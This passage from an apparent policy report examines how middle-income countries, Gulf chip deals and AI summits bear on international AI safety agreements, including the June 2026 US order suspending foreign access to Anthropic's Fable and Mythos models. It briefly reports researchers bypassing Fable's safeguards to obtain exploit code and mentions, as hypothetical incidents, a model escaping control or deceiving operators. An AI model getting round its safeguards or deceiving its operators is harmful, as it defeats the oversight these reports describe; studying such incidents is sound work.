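Brazil has the second-largest body of binding rules in the sample, but they cover courts, elections and crime. Its National Council of Justice, which governs the courts, requires them to report harmful events involving generative AI within 72 hours and can order corrections. This is one of only three provisions in the study that set both a deadline and a consequence for failing to report, and the other two are from the EU. Because the duty falls on courts, an AI company whose model escaped its controls would not have to report the escape under this rule.

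India's only binding provision on AI comes from its rules for online platforms, which the government amended in February 2026. A platform that fails to act on certain illegal material loses its legal protection for what users post. India's cyber-response agency, CERT-In, also expects organisations to report cyber incidents within six hours, and now lists AI-assisted attacks among them. Connecting this existing reporting system to an international scheme would be easier than building a new one. But the system was designed for breaches and attacks, so a model that deceived its operators without breaking into anything might go unreported.

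Officials in India have also considered whether penalties discourage honesty. The national incident database proposed in the AI governance guidelines would carry no penalties, and a central bank committee recommended tolerance towards financial firms that report in good faith. Schwab and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that deliberately omits penalties. An international scheme could reasonably copy this approach, since its members would depend on companies to disclose failures that nobody else can see.

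The Emirates have 32 provisions, including ten of the sample's 24 prohibitions on capabilities and most of its prohibitions on loss of control. These prohibitions appear mainly in unenforceable ethics principles, such as the principle that AI should not be able to hurt or deceive people autonomously. The country's two binding provisions are data-protection rules for the Dubai International Financial Centre, a business district with its own legal system.

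However, a rule's legal form doesn't always show how binding it is in practice. An expert told Schwab and colleagues that the Emirati central bank's AI guidance works like binding law, because a bank that ignores it risks losing its licence. In June 2026 the Emirates also created a federal authority for AI and data with enforcement powers. The rulers can issue federal laws by decree, so they could probably turn an international commitment into domestic law much faster than Brazil could, and could also reverse it faster.

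### Three bills and two new laws

Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023, passed the Senate in December 2024. The Senate's text would sort AI systems by risk, ban some uses and allow fines of up to R$50 million per violation. Unlike the Kenyan and Nigerian bills, it would also require AI providers to report serious incidents. Article 42 weakens this requirement by leaving the reporting deadline to an authority that has not yet set it.

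The bill has been stuck in the Chamber of Deputies since then. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out an immediate vote because the rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still writing his report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento*. Motta also wanted to talk to the Senate first, as Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. Any changes by the Chamber would send the bill back to the Senate, so an early agreement could save months. In late August, during the election campaign, Ribeiro was still the rapporteur and was presenting the digital economy as an opportunity Brazil should not miss, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026). The final text may therefore be more favorable to industry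 than the Senate's.

Meanwhile, legislators have advanced a separate, narrower bill. TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026) reports that the science committee approved it in June. The bill would give consumers a right to human review of automated decisions and require audits for discrimination. Like the national AI plan, it mainly addresses how AI affects Brazilians in daily life.

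Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill, published in February 2026, would impose duties on AI providers, including risk assessments before release. It would create an Artificial Intelligence Commissioner with enforcement powers and have a regulator accredit independent auditors. The bill is in a parliamentary committee. Kenya's other AI documents, a national strategy and a code of practice, are not binding.

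Nigeria's draft is the National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill of November 2025, which covers much more than AI. It too would require providers to assess risks. A regulator would accredit AI auditors, and the minister would publish a yearly evaluation of compliance. The bill contains no prohibitions and no duty to report incidents. If passed unchanged, it would give Nigeria a stronger legal basis for joint testing than for an incident-reporting scheme.

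Schwab and colleagues point out that the countries drafting some of the strictest duties have little AI industry, while Japan, Singapore and others with larger AI industries prefer voluntary rules. They leave open whether one causes the other. A causal link is plausible, since a Kenyan legislator who regulates model developers imposes costs mostly on foreigners. But drafting a strict bill takes little effort, and foreign companies can lobby against it or threaten to withdraw a service before it becomes law.

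Two other middle-income countries have already enacted general AI laws. Kazakhstan's president signed one in November 2025, and Vietnam's National Assembly passed another the following month. Both laws sort AI systems by risk and require labels on some AI-generated content, and Vietnam's also provides for reporting serious incidents, but neither limits training compute. In both countries the legislature rarely resists the government, which may explain why they finished before Brazil, where the bill is more than three years old. Kazakhstan has joined both American and Chinese groupings despite having an AI law, so such a law is a poor guide to which side a country will work with.

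### Can such laws reach frontier developers?

In January 2026, Anton Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* argued that safety advocates should stop trying to use middle powers' laws to change how American and Chinese companies build AI. His main example is the AI Act of the EU, a far larger market than Brazil or Nigeria. He thinks the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice is well designed, but that the EU would struggle to enforce anything burdensome because a developer could ask the US government to intervene. He also doubts that the code's transparency rules add enough to California's to justify the effort.

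Leicht expects this approach to weaken over time. Rules that reach companies abroad work best when few politicians are watching, as with the EU's data-protection law, which gave firms time to build their systems around it. Governments now treat AI as a strategic asset, and Washington watches closely for foreign rules that affect its companies. A country that tries to impose such rules anyway uses up bargaining power that it could have put toward its own interests, and its safety advocates lose credibility at home.

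Leicht argues that these countries should work on how AI is used on their own territory. They could invest in defences against AI-enabled crime and terrorism, since they cannot make the models safer. They could also prepare for job losses, which he considers a greater danger outside the United States because other governments cannot tax the companies that gain. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) make the economic case for this approach, arguing that middle powers can compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

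Most of Leicht's examples are European. Leicht's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* (July 2026) treats low- and middle-income countries as a separate case. They usually have no vital asset in the AI supply chain to misuse, so they have fewer ways to make the mistakes he warns about. Nigeria has even less chance than the EU of constraining OpenAI by law, but it also has less bargaining power to waste by trying. India and Brazil fall between Nigeria and the EU because AI companies want access to their customers.

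Schwab and colleagues reply that most of these jurisdictions have already done what Leicht recommends. The jurisdictions place duties mainly on government buyers, banks, platforms and other users of AI, which Schwab and colleagues see as a deliberate choice to govern a different layer. They also think governments could do more without waiting for a treaty, for instance by giving existing evaluation bodies the power to act on their findings. If several large economies asked for the same safety evidence before buying a model, developers would have a commercial reason to produce it wherever they were based.

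The data support part of each position. They confirm that these countries mostly regulate the use of AI, but they cannot show whether stricter laws would change developers' behavior, because the study coded legal texts and did not observe companies. No middle-income country in the sample has put a binding safety duty on a frontier developer, so Leicht's prediction about such duties remains untested there. If Brazil's bill passes with its reporting duties intact, American companies will have to decide whether to comply, and their decisions would be better evidence than either side has now.

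The dispute has limited bearing on safety agreements. Leicht objects to one country using its law to constrain companies in another. Under a treaty that included the United States and China, each would use its own laws to constrain its developers, and India or Brazil would only need to govern the companies, chips and users on its own territory. India's and Brazil's present laws are a reasonable start for sharing incident reports and controlling harmful uses, but give them little power to police training.

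### What the public thinks

A legislature is more likely to pass such laws if voters want them. Two large surveys from around the start of 2025 give comparable figures, though they predate many of the AI incidents of 2026, which may have changed some people's views.

The Pew Research Center surveyed adults in 25 countries, including more than 28,000 outside the United States. Across the countries, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited. In Brazil, about half were more concerned than excited, one of the highest shares in the survey. A median of 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 74% in Indonesia and 89% in India, the highest share in the survey.

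The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries, about 1,000 in each. Overall, 46% were willing to trust AI systems, with an average of 57% in emerging economies and 39% in advanced ones. In India and Nigeria the share was around three-quarters or higher. Yet 70% of all respondents thought AI needed regulation, so many must both trust AI and want it regulated.

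Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025), in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, argue that safety serves development by building trust. They say Kenya's mobile-money service M-PESA spread partly because users believed it was secure, and that safety rules could help AI spread in the same way. They also argue that failures are expensive, citing a 2022 ransomware attack that cost Costa Rica about 2.4% of its yearly GDP. The cost of failure is the better argument to make to a finance minister. The argument from trust is stronger in Brazil, where people are more worried about AI, than in India and Nigeria. The Melbourne survey suggests that most people in those two countries already trust AI, so their governments have less need of safety rules to win them over.

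### Whom the surveys reach

The Melbourne survey used online panels, which are a poor guide to national opinion where many people are offline. Suppose 75% of an online sample in Nigeria supports a rule, and the sample perfectly represents the roughly 41% of Nigerians who use the internet. National support could then range from about 31% (0.41 × 75%) if nobody offline agreed to about 90% if everyone offline did. Neither extreme is likely, but interviewing more people online would not narrow the range.

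Online panels also tend to attract people who are younger, more urban and better educated than the average Nigerian or Indian. These people probably use AI more, which may explain some of the high trust. Such surveys are still useful for learning about the people most likely to use AI and to complain about it to their government.

Pew interviewed people face to face in India, Indonesia, Nigeria, Kenya and Brazil, so its national figures are more reliable. Only 14% of adults in India and 12% in Kenya told Pew they had heard a lot about AI, compared with about half in the United States and Japan. Opinions about something people have barely heard of can change quickly, especially after an accident or a political campaign. India's 89% may also reflect general confidence in the government more than any view of its AI policy.

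### From regulation to international limits

People who want AI regulation may have different rules in mind. A Brazilian worried about fake election videos, a Nigerian worried about fraud and a scientist worried about losing control of AI could all tell a pollster that they support regulation.

The best evidence of public support for international action comes from the Melbourne survey, in which 76% of respondents favoured international laws, compared with 69% who favoured regulation by their own government. This suggests that the public does not object to international rules in principle. But the question did not mention a cap on training, foreign inspectors or slower access to new models, and support usually falls when a survey mentions such drawbacks. The 76% is therefore weak evidence of support for a treaty like Scher and colleagues'.

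Who writes the rules for AI may matter to the public as much as what the rules require. Across the countries Pew surveyed, a median of 53% of adults trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. Individual countries may differ a lot from these medians, but the figures suggest that a treaty run by the United States and China would start with little public confidence in either. An Indian or Brazilian government that wanted to stay out could cite that distrust to justify its decision.

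## Gulf chip deals and the June 2026 cut-off of foreign access to models

Laws and polls indicate how easily a country could carry out an agreement, but deals over AI chips and models are better evidence of what its government would give up to get something it wants. The United States has spent several years deciding which Gulf buyers may have its best chips, and in June 2026 it briefly ordered an American company to cut off all foreigners' access to two leading models. Supporters of trading access for restraint expect states to accept limits or inspection in return for technology. The United States asked Gulf buyers for restraint mainly in their dealings with China.

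### What the Gulf monarchies want

The United Arab Emirates appointed the world's first minister for AI in 2017 and aims to be a leading AI country by 2031. Saudi Arabia's 2020 strategy aimed for a place among the top fifteen by 2030. Both governments want industries that will outlast oil, and each backs a national AI company. The Emirati company is G42, an Abu Dhabi group that runs data centres and develops models. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the Emirates' national security adviser. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, which the crown prince launched in May 2025 to build data centres, Arabic models and applications.

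Gulf officials hoped to make the region the third centre of AI after the United States and China, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). With enough of the best American chips, G42 and Humain could have trained their own frontier models. Some observers thought the Emirati and Saudi governments also wanted to give Washington a lasting reason to defend them.

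These ambitions may already be shrinking. Before the war with Iran began in early 2026, Saudi officials had started to emphasise applications over training new models, and the Emirati AI minister was describing a measured expansion. Recent deals fit this change. Saudi Aramco is working with IBM on industrial AI, and G42 with the Spanish bank Santander. A government that mainly wants to use AI would lose little from a cap on frontier training, as long as it could still buy the models.

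### From Chinese suppliers to American licences

In October 2023 the United States began requiring a licence for exports of advanced AI chips to the Gulf. G42 had used Huawei equipment, and American officials feared that China could obtain restricted technology through the company. In December 2023 G42's chief executive said it would phase out Chinese hardware. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, under an arrangement that included assurances to the US and Emirati governments.

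This is probably the clearest case in the Gulf of restraint in exchange for access, though the restraint concerned G42's suppliers. The break with Huawei may also have been incomplete, because Just Security suggests that the State Department was still worried about G42's reported ties to the company when it considered later chip sales.

The Biden administration's "diffusion rule" of January 2025 would have sorted countries into tiers with different access to chips. The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, just before the president visited the Gulf. During that visit the United States and the Emirates agreed to build a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, starting with one gigawatt. The Emirates also promised matching investments in American data centres.

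The older licence requirement remained, and approvals came slowly. The Commerce Department reportedly pressed the Emirates to fulfil their investment pledges first. Just Security notes that the approvals came after Sheikh Tahnoon bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the families of President Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. The order of events does not prove a connection, but buyers who suspect that personal or financial ties decide who gets chips have less reason to spend money on safeguards.

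On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to each of G42 and Humain. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", with the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) monitoring compliance, but did not list the requirements. Two months later the Middle East Institute urged the department to publish them, so that buyers would know what to provide for site security, cybersecurity and preventing leaks to restricted countries.

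Both companies accepted these conditions for far fewer chips than they wanted, which suggests the United States could have asked for more, such as notice of any very large training run. Each licence covered enough chips to perform 10^26 operations in under three weeks, but the department's statement does not mention the models the buyers might train.

### The July 2026 rule

In July 2026 the Commerce Department moved the Emirates out of two groups of countries that face extra restrictions over missiles and chemical and biological weapons. It put them in Country Group A:5, alongside many of America's closest allies. Just Security wrote that this gave the Emirati government and G42 "near-unfettered access" to American AI technology, without the security conditions on earlier shipments. But the law firm Morgan Lewis wrote in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) that the rule does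 not generally ease exports of advanced chips to the Emirates.

The rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, shows that the two accounts are about different buyers.

| Buyer in the Emirates | Needs a licence for advanced AI chips? | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No | Excludes state-owned companies and government contractors |
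| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No | Approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No | No expiry date |
| Everyone else | Yes | Can apply to join the approved list |

Just Security is right that the most important buyers no longer need a licence for new chips, so the department has none to attach conditions to. Morgan Lewis is right that other companies in the Emirates still need one. Just Security goes too far in extending this to state-backed companies "like G42", because the rule names only G42 and Core42 and excludes other state-owned firms from the government's approval. The rule also does not mention the conditions of the November 2025 licence, which may still apply to chips G42 bought under it.

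Some controls remain. The company receiving the chips and every end user must be on the approved list. General export rules still require licences for prohibited uses, such as weapons programmes, and for prohibited users. The commerce secretary decides on new applicants within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The criteria for commercial applicants are American security and foreign policy interests and the applicant's compliance record. BIS has an export control officer in the Emirates who works with local authorities to stop buyers from diverting goods.

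Beyond this, the published terms do not deal with AI safety. They do not require model testing, incident reports or notice of large training runs. The controls on weapons uses partly address the fear that AI will help people build biological weapons, but they concern what a buyer intends to do with American goods. If G42 trained a model that escaped its operators' control, that alone would not breach the published terms.

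The new terms may be weaker even at preventing diversion. According to Just Security, the earlier licences limited Chinese customers' remote use of Emirati data centres, but those limits no longer apply. It also warns that the US government will know less about how the data centres protect model weights from theft.

The official reasons for the change had little to do with AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the Emirates' military partnership with the United States, their support for Operation Epic Fury (the American campaign against Iran), their commitment to prevent diversion, and their renewed investment pledges. Just Security found no new security commitments in return, apart from a reported promise that G42 would become mostly American-owned. That change in ownership would extend the reach of American law over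 G42's operations, which could help a future safety regulator.

Saudi Arabia still needs licences, and Just Security expects it to ask for the same treatment. The official in charge of export controls told Congress in July that the administration no longer plans to replace the diffusion rule. Without a general rule, each government has to negotiate its own deal.

By contrast, the United States currently has no chip licence through which to ask India, Brazil, Indonesia or Nigeria for safeguards. On paper, the licence requirement for advanced chips is worldwide, but BIS currently enforces it only for certain groups of countries, which include none of these four, and for companies with headquarters or parent companies in China and other embargoed countries. BIS could start enforcing the worldwide requirement again.

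### Promised chips and the Iran war

A country with permission to buy chips may not yet have them installed in a data centre. The figures below come from Just Security and describe the situation just before the July rule.

| | G42 | Humain |
|---|---|---|
| Sought or announced | 100,000 chips a year | 600,000 chips over three years |
| Approved in November 2025 | 35,000 | 35,000 |
| Delivered | A "first batch" of undisclosed size | At least some, from December 2025 |

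Humain's licence covered about 6% of its announced total. G42's 35,000 chips would fill about a tenth of the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi, or 7% using the Middle East Institute's estimate that a gigawatt needs around 500,000 chips.

The war has widened this gap. Iran responded to American and Israeli strikes by attacking the Gulf monarchies, and data centres in Bahrain and the Emirates were among the first targets. Amazon's servers in both countries went offline in early March and were still down in July, when Iranian missiles hit the company's Bahrain sites again. Iran's Revolutionary Guards also threatened the Abu Dhabi campus. Satellite images suggest that construction there continues, but disrupted ports and supply chains have almost certainly slowed it.

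Speed was the Emirates' main advantage as a host. Before the war, connecting a 100-megawatt data centre took about 22 months there, versus about 24 in the United States. Just Security assumes a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs other than computing equipment, and a yearly war-insurance premium of 0.5% of the investment. Under those assumptions, a data centre in the Emirates would probably earn less than one in the United States.

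The Gulf monarchies are therefore less likely to become independent AI powers soon than their announcements imply. Their data centres are within range of Iranian missiles, which makes them more dependent on American protection and adds to Washington's bargaining power, whatever happens to chip licences. But the war also gave the United States a reason to reward the Emirates, which it did by dropping conditions. A safety agreement that relied on chip licences could be weakened in the same way whenever a buyer became militarily useful.

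### Eighteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing software flaws.

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities quickly enough, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government's letter cited national security without giving details. An official confirmed that the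 Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) suggests that it rested on a power to tell a company by private letter that it needs an export licence for activity that might help develop weapons of mass destruction. The Commerce Department had often sent such letters about chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but an order covering all foreigners everywhere was unprecedented.

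The immediate cause of the order was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same task to several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration. If that finding is right, the order denied foreign attackers very little. Anthropic had a strong interest in reaching that conclusion, but it named the models, so others could repeat the test.

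The US government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, prompt notice of serious bypasses, and computing power for official testing. Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

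The threat of lost access may therefore have quickly produced some safeguards. But the United States obtained them from an American company it already had authority over. It asked nothing of foreign governments, so none of them could have prevented the cut-off or ended it sooner by behaving differently.

Accounts differ on whether the United States later lifted its export restrictions on Mythos. *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026) reported that they remained in place, but a letter quoted in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) ended the licence requirement for both models. By then, Anthropic had restored Mythos only to a set of American organisations and was still coordinating with the government on access for other partners. In practice, foreign applicants therefore still depended on American approval, but had no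 published criteria to meet.

### How other governments reacted

India had more at stake than most countries, since it is Anthropic's second-largest market. Anthropic released an earlier version of Mythos in April to about forty organisations, of which only Britain's AI Security Institute was outside the United States, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The Wire cites a report that India gained access to that version in early June, days before the cut-off. Soon afterwards S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at India's IT ministry, described India as still exploring participation in Glasswing, so any access it had was probably limited.

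Krishnan said India could not wait for approval. The ministry had begun testing critical software with other models, which he estimated were 60–70% as capable as Mythos, while still trying to join Glasswing. Free Press Journal relays a report that the government asked NITI Aayog to find gaps in the country's AI strategy, and Outlook Business quotes Abhay Karandikar, a NITI Aayog member, calling for self-reliance.

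*Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) describes proposals made in a public debate for a fund of 500 billion rupees a year. That is nearly five times the IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget, but the Mission has struggled to spend much smaller sums.

India had joined the US-led Pax Silica group, whose members included Britain, Japan and South Korea, in February, but membership did not exempt it from the order. Nikhil Narendran, an Indian lawyer whom Gupta interviewed, wants India to seek the same treatment as American allies, or at least a transparent framework for trusted partners. If the criteria for such a framework were published, India would know what it had to do to keep its access. They could include safety measures, such as testing models before use or reporting incidents.

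European politicians also called for more independence. The European Commission said that such measures should not discriminate against partners, Euronews (2026) reports. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared reliance on a few AI models with the risks that built up before the 2008 financial crisis, according to Stan (2026). The German politician Sergey Lagodinsky proposed pooling computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain.

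In response to the cut-off, Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, criticised Britain for putting safety ahead of building AI capacity, as Nolan (2026) reports in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. The United States had justified the cut-off as a security measure, but some of those affected concluded that they needed to compete.

Statements made in the week of the cut-off may not lead to much. The European Commission had published its plan for technological sovereignty on 3 June, nine days before the order, and India's AI and semiconductor programmes are older still. The cut-off strengthened the case for these existing efforts, but there is little evidence so far of how much extra money followed.

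### When a threat to withhold access works

A simple calculation helps explain both the Gulf deals and the June order. Suppose a government values access at V, measured against the best alternative it could get. If it adopts a safeguard that costs it K, its chance of keeping access is c, and if it refuses, the chance is n. Adopting the safeguard is worthwhile only if

(c − n) × V > K.

Suppose a government values access to a model at 10 (V), and adopting a safeguard costs it 3 (K). If the safeguard raises its chance of access from 0.5 (n) to 0.9 (c), the government gains 4, so it accepts. In June 2026, nothing a foreign government did could affect its access, so c and n were equal and adopting the safeguard would have gained it nothing, however much it wanted the model. The Commerce Department asked for no safeguards on training when it approved G42 in July, so adopting them would have gained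 the company nothing either.

The value of access may change faster than the politics. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, by Winter-Levy and two Carnegie colleagues (2026), sets out four scenarios called "Chokepoint World", "Transform or Die", "Tiered Access" and "Adopt for Advantage". They depend on how fast the leading models improve and on the "frontier premium", meaning how large a gap separates those models from cheaper substitutes, such as open-weight ones.

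In Chokepoint World, AI progress is fast and the best models are far ahead of the rest. A few companies build systems that others cannot copy, and they learn to stop rivals from training cheaper models on their outputs. The United States keeps its lead in chips and pulls further ahead of China. It then has the means and motive to restrict access to the best models. Winter-Levy and colleagues see the June order as an early sign of this. American allies might lobby for their government agencies to have access, but their public would get much less.

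American demands for safeguards would be most powerful in such a world. Winter-Levy and colleagues advise some middle powers to seek a position in the AI supply chain that would make the United States reluctant to cut them off, which they think is useful in almost every scenario. A country with such a position could bargain over the terms of a safety agreement or resist them. The Gulf monarchies can offer energy, money and sites for data centres, but Nigeria has nothing comparable.

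If the gap is small, a government that loses access to an American model can switch to a downloadable one. In the example above, halving V to 5 reduces the gain from adopting the safeguard to 2, which is less than its cost. This is a problem for enforcing safety through suppliers, because a small gap also means that capable models are widely available. The United States would have the least influence over foreign users when the most users had dangerous models.

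The pace of progress affects how long this influence lasts. If progress is slow, a state has time to build a substitute or wait for an open-weight model to catch up, but if it is fast, today's substitute may soon be far behind. The two variables are linked, as Winter-Levy and colleagues acknowledge, because progress that depends on ever more computing power would probably be fast and would widen the leaders' advantage.

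The best open-weight model trails the leading models by six or seven months in cyber skills. Many companies could tolerate that lag, but a government defending its banks might not if attackers already had a newer model.

### Leverage or a push towards independence

The Gulf deals partly support the view that dependence lets suppliers require safeguards. G42 moved away from Chinese equipment, and both champions accepted security and reporting conditions to buy a fraction of the chips they wanted. The Emirates made a similar bargain before, giving up uranium enrichment in return for American nuclear technology, so there is no good reason to assume they would refuse safety conditions on AI. They have had little chance to accept or refuse such conditions, because the United States has not publicly included them in its terms.

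Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, whom Nolan quotes, argues the opposite. He expects unilateral control to increase American leverage in the short term but to encourage allies to depend less on American AI later. India's reaction partly fits this. Its government started using other models but kept asking for Mythos, which suggests that it distrusted its supplier but had no better alternative.

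The more immediate risk is that users switch to models without a supplier's safeguards. Gupta reports that Indian companies were considering the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and Qwen, which they can run on their own machines. Companies that switch are unlikely to return quickly, because they would have to repeat performance tests, retraining and regulatory certification. Fable's filters and monitoring protect against misuse only while people use Fable. No company monitors a downloaded model for dangerous requests, and its users can remove any safeguards it came with.

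Much of this damage comes from unpredictability, which suppliers could reduce without giving up their leverage. Anthropic itself supports a legal power to block unsafe releases if the process is transparent and based on technical facts. Applying the same principle abroad would mean telling governments in advance which safeguards would guarantee them access and how they can appeal. The United States would have to honor those terms even when a trade dispute or a war tempted it to cut off access.

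G42's approval gives the Commerce Department a chance to try this. If G42 has not become an American company by 6 April 2027, it will have to apply to keep its licence-free access to chips. The department could then ask G42 to report large training runs and serious incidents in return for access with no expiry date.

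## Which countries join which AI bodies and declarations

Chip licences are bargains between two governments, while summits, UN bodies and new international organisations involve dozens. Since 2023, these meetings and bodies have produced a long record of which countries signed what. This record is weaker evidence than the chip deals because few of the documents call for a government to give anything up.

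### Eight countries and eleven forums

The table covers eight non-aligned states and the main civilian forums, in date order. "Yes" means the government signed, endorsed or joined. A dash means the country is missing from a list known to be incomplete, so it may have joined.

| Forum | India | Brazil | Indonesia | Nigeria | Saudi Arabia | UAE | Kenya | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
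| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Network of AI safety institutes, founders, November 2024 | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Council of Europe convention, as of July 2025 | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
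| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| Pax Silica, as of June 2026 | Yes | – | – | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| WAICO, as of August 2026 | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Paris Declaration ("Paris Call"), November 2026 | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
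| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |

In the UN row, "Yes" means only that the state is a UN member and neither opposed nor abstained in the vote that appointed the panel. The WAICO row uses the member list in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, and the Pax Silica row uses The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

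A "No" may mean only that a country was not asked to sign. Britain invited fewer than thirty governments to Bletchley, and South Africa was probably never asked. In Seoul, leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a separate declaration that none of these eight countries joined.

Kenya has the widest spread of memberships. It helped found the network of safety institutes alongside the United States and Britain, and belongs to WAICO with China and Russia.

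### What members take on

The next table sets each forum against the four levels of coordination, which run from sharing information to binding limits with verification.

| Forum | What members take on | Level of coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | Recognise the risks of frontier models and keep discussing them | Leads towards information-sharing |
| Seoul ministerial statement | Work towards shared thresholds for severe risk | Aims at common standards |
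| Network of institutes | Compare methods and run joint tests | Joint testing |
| Paris 2025 | Support principles on access, work and sustainability | None |
| Council of Europe convention | Assess and reduce AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Binding national duties, but no joint testing or training limit |
| UN panel and Dialogue | Receive a yearly scientific report and discuss policy | Information-sharing |
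| New Delhi | Support voluntary principles and shared safety tools | Could support joint testing |
| Pax Silica | Cooperate on chips, minerals and AI supply chains | None |
| WAICO | Take part in a council and in training and technology projects | None so far |
| Paris 2026 | Build a common evaluation framework and share incident reports | Information-sharing and joint testing, as political promises |
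| San Francisco | Set up working groups to protect sensitive technology | Security against theft; little on safety |

None of these documents caps training or allows foreign inspectors into data centres. Only the Council of Europe convention and the WAICO agreement are treaties, and the WAICO agreement creates an organisation without restricting what its members build.

### February to July 2026

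The UN General Assembly agreed in August 2025, without a vote, to create a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In February 2026 it appointed the panel's forty members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The panel's mandate excludes military AI, and its reports cannot prescribe policy.

Later that month India hosted the fourth global AI summit. Both the United States and China endorsed its New Delhi Declaration (Bhavsar, *AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). Published counts of the endorsers differ slightly. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists 86 countries and two international organisations on the closing day. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, bringing the total to the 91 endorsers given in Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*. Global Government Forum's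 *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) counts 89 countries and the EU, apparently leaving out the second organisation, the UN's agricultural fund IFAD.

The declaration has seven pillars, one of which is secure and trusted AI. Its main safety initiative is the Trusted AI Commons, a collaborative project, according to Millennium Post's *AI for All*. The summit also produced a voluntary charter on spreading access to basic AI resources. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* describes the declaration's principles as voluntary too, and Vikaspedia notes its emphasis on respect for national sovereignty, so a government could endorse all of this without changing its plans.

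Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, told the Delhi summit that the United States rejected global governance of AI, but the United States then endorsed the summit's declaration. NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration* reports that India's IT minister celebrated more than $250 billion in promised infrastructure investment. The summit's session on safety coordination produced no binding commitments.

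India joined Pax Silica, an American supply-chain group, in New Delhi in the same week that it collected Chinese and American support for its own declaration. Jacob Helberg, the US official responsible for the initiative, presented India's membership as a stand against economic coercion, according to Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reports that neither India nor Brazil was among the first members.

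Pax Silica grew quickly, and 35 economies signed a statement on "AI opportunity" at its second summit in June. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* describes the statement as a declaration on regulatory policy. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean counts 24 member countries plus the EU and Taiwan. Bean also lists criticisms that the group is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out important countries such as Canada and Mexico.

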